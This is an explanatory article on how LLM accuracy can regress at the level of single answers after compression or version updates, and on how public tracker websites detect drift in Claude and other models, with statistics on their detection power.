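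On 25,282 questions, one compressed version of a model was right 42.48% of the time, compared with 42.43% for the original. Yet 8.7% of its answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse, about 1,100 in each direction. Another compressed version changed 9.0% of answers, with about 1,240 going from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right. McNemar's test detected no decline in the first version and a clear decline in the second. Even without an update, rerunning the original model with the same settings changed 1.3% of its answers.

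In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu looked for a way to predict which questions a model would stop answering correctly after an update. They studied six updates to small open models, such as the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Average accuracy rose with every update, by 4 to 29 points, but each new model also failed some questions that its predecessor had answered correctly. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the new models in the five updates they focused on each failed 10 to 17 problems that the old ones had solved.

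One of these problems asks how many collisions occur when n cars drive towards n others. Each car meets every car coming the other way, so the answer is n × n. Qwen2.5 got this right, but the newer Qwen3 wrote n × (n − 1) / 2, the formula for the number of pairs within a single group.

Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including how confident each model was and how differently the two versions rated the same answer. None worked best for every task and every update. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions. For code, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text helped most often, but not consistently. The old model's confidence was little better than chance at predicting which HumanEval tasks broke.

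They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This gave a clear overall gain of 1.8 points in one of the three cases they describe. In the other two, it lost about as many correct answers from the new model as it restored from the old one.

The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently. Most users of Claude or GPT couldn't calculate these signs anyway, because doing so requires internal data that vendors don't release. Teams can instead keep a set of tasks that matter to them and rerun it before switching versions. If a task fails, they can run it several more times on both versions.

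### Public trackers

Several websites rerun fixed tasks on live models, which saves users the cost of doing it themselves. They differ in whether they test the whole product or only the model:

| Tracker | What it runs | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginlab | 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks a day | The latest Claude Code |
| Did They Nerf Claude? | 50 science questions twice a day | Claude Code |
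| AI Stupid Level | 7 coding tasks, 7 attempts each, every four hours, plus other tests | The API |
| The LLM Weather Report | Single questions without tools | The API |

Marginlab's daily score is too noisy to detect most changes. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate must change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with a day's 50 results, 4.8 points with a week's 350, and 2.3 points with about a month's 1,400. Because measured scores vary by chance, a true fall of exactly that size would still be missed about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true fall must be about 20 points with a day's results, 7 with a week's or 3.3 with a month's.

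In April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code that lowered scores by 3% on one of the company's broader tests. The limit lasted four days. Marginlab would probably have missed the problem, because it would have collected only 200 results in that time, and a change would have to be about 7 points to be statistically significant.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% significance level would report a change on about 18 days a year even if the product stayed the same. Monthly totals are more precise, but if they come from the same 50 tasks, they are much better evidence of changes on those tasks than on other work. Marginlab always uses the newest Claude Code and the newest leading model, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. This is right for measuring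 what customers get, but a fall in the score could come from either Claude Code or the model.

AI Stupid Level uses the Page-Hinkley test, which is better suited to slow declines because it adds up small shortfalls over many days. Each day, the software subtracts the model's score for that day from its average so far, then subtracts 1 more point to allow for noise. It adds the result to a running total, in which random good and bad days mostly cancel out, and raises an alarm when the total climbs 30 points above its lowest level. If a model's score falls by 5 points and stays there, the total grows by about 4 points a day and triggers an alarm after about eight days. A 3-point fall takes about 15 days.

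In simulations with typical noise, AI Stupid Level detected about nine in ten lasting 3-point falls in coding and reasoning scores within 30 days, and nearly all 5-point falls. By its own account, it will miss falls of 2 points or less. Tool-use scores vary more and have a stricter alarm, which catches fewer than half of 3-point falls within 30 days.

The site's record on real declines is less convincing. In September 2026 it retracted 446 incidents from an hourly check that had raised an alarm at any 10% fall without testing for significance. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) reports no confirmed decline in 1,332 days of model monitoring, and seven alerts that nothing else confirmed. The share of real declines it catches is therefore unknown. On 8 November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* showed no active alarm for any of 25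 models. That is some evidence against a large decline on its tasks, but it doesn't rule out a small one, or one in other kinds of work.

AI Stupid Level's use of the API is a more serious limitation for someone worried about Claude Code, because even a perfect API tracker would have missed the harness faults of spring 2026. The LLM Weather Report's *About & Methodology* explains that the site deliberately leaves out agents and tools so that a change in score can be attributed to the model rather than the software around it. A tracker that tests only the model is most useful alongside one that runs Claude Code.
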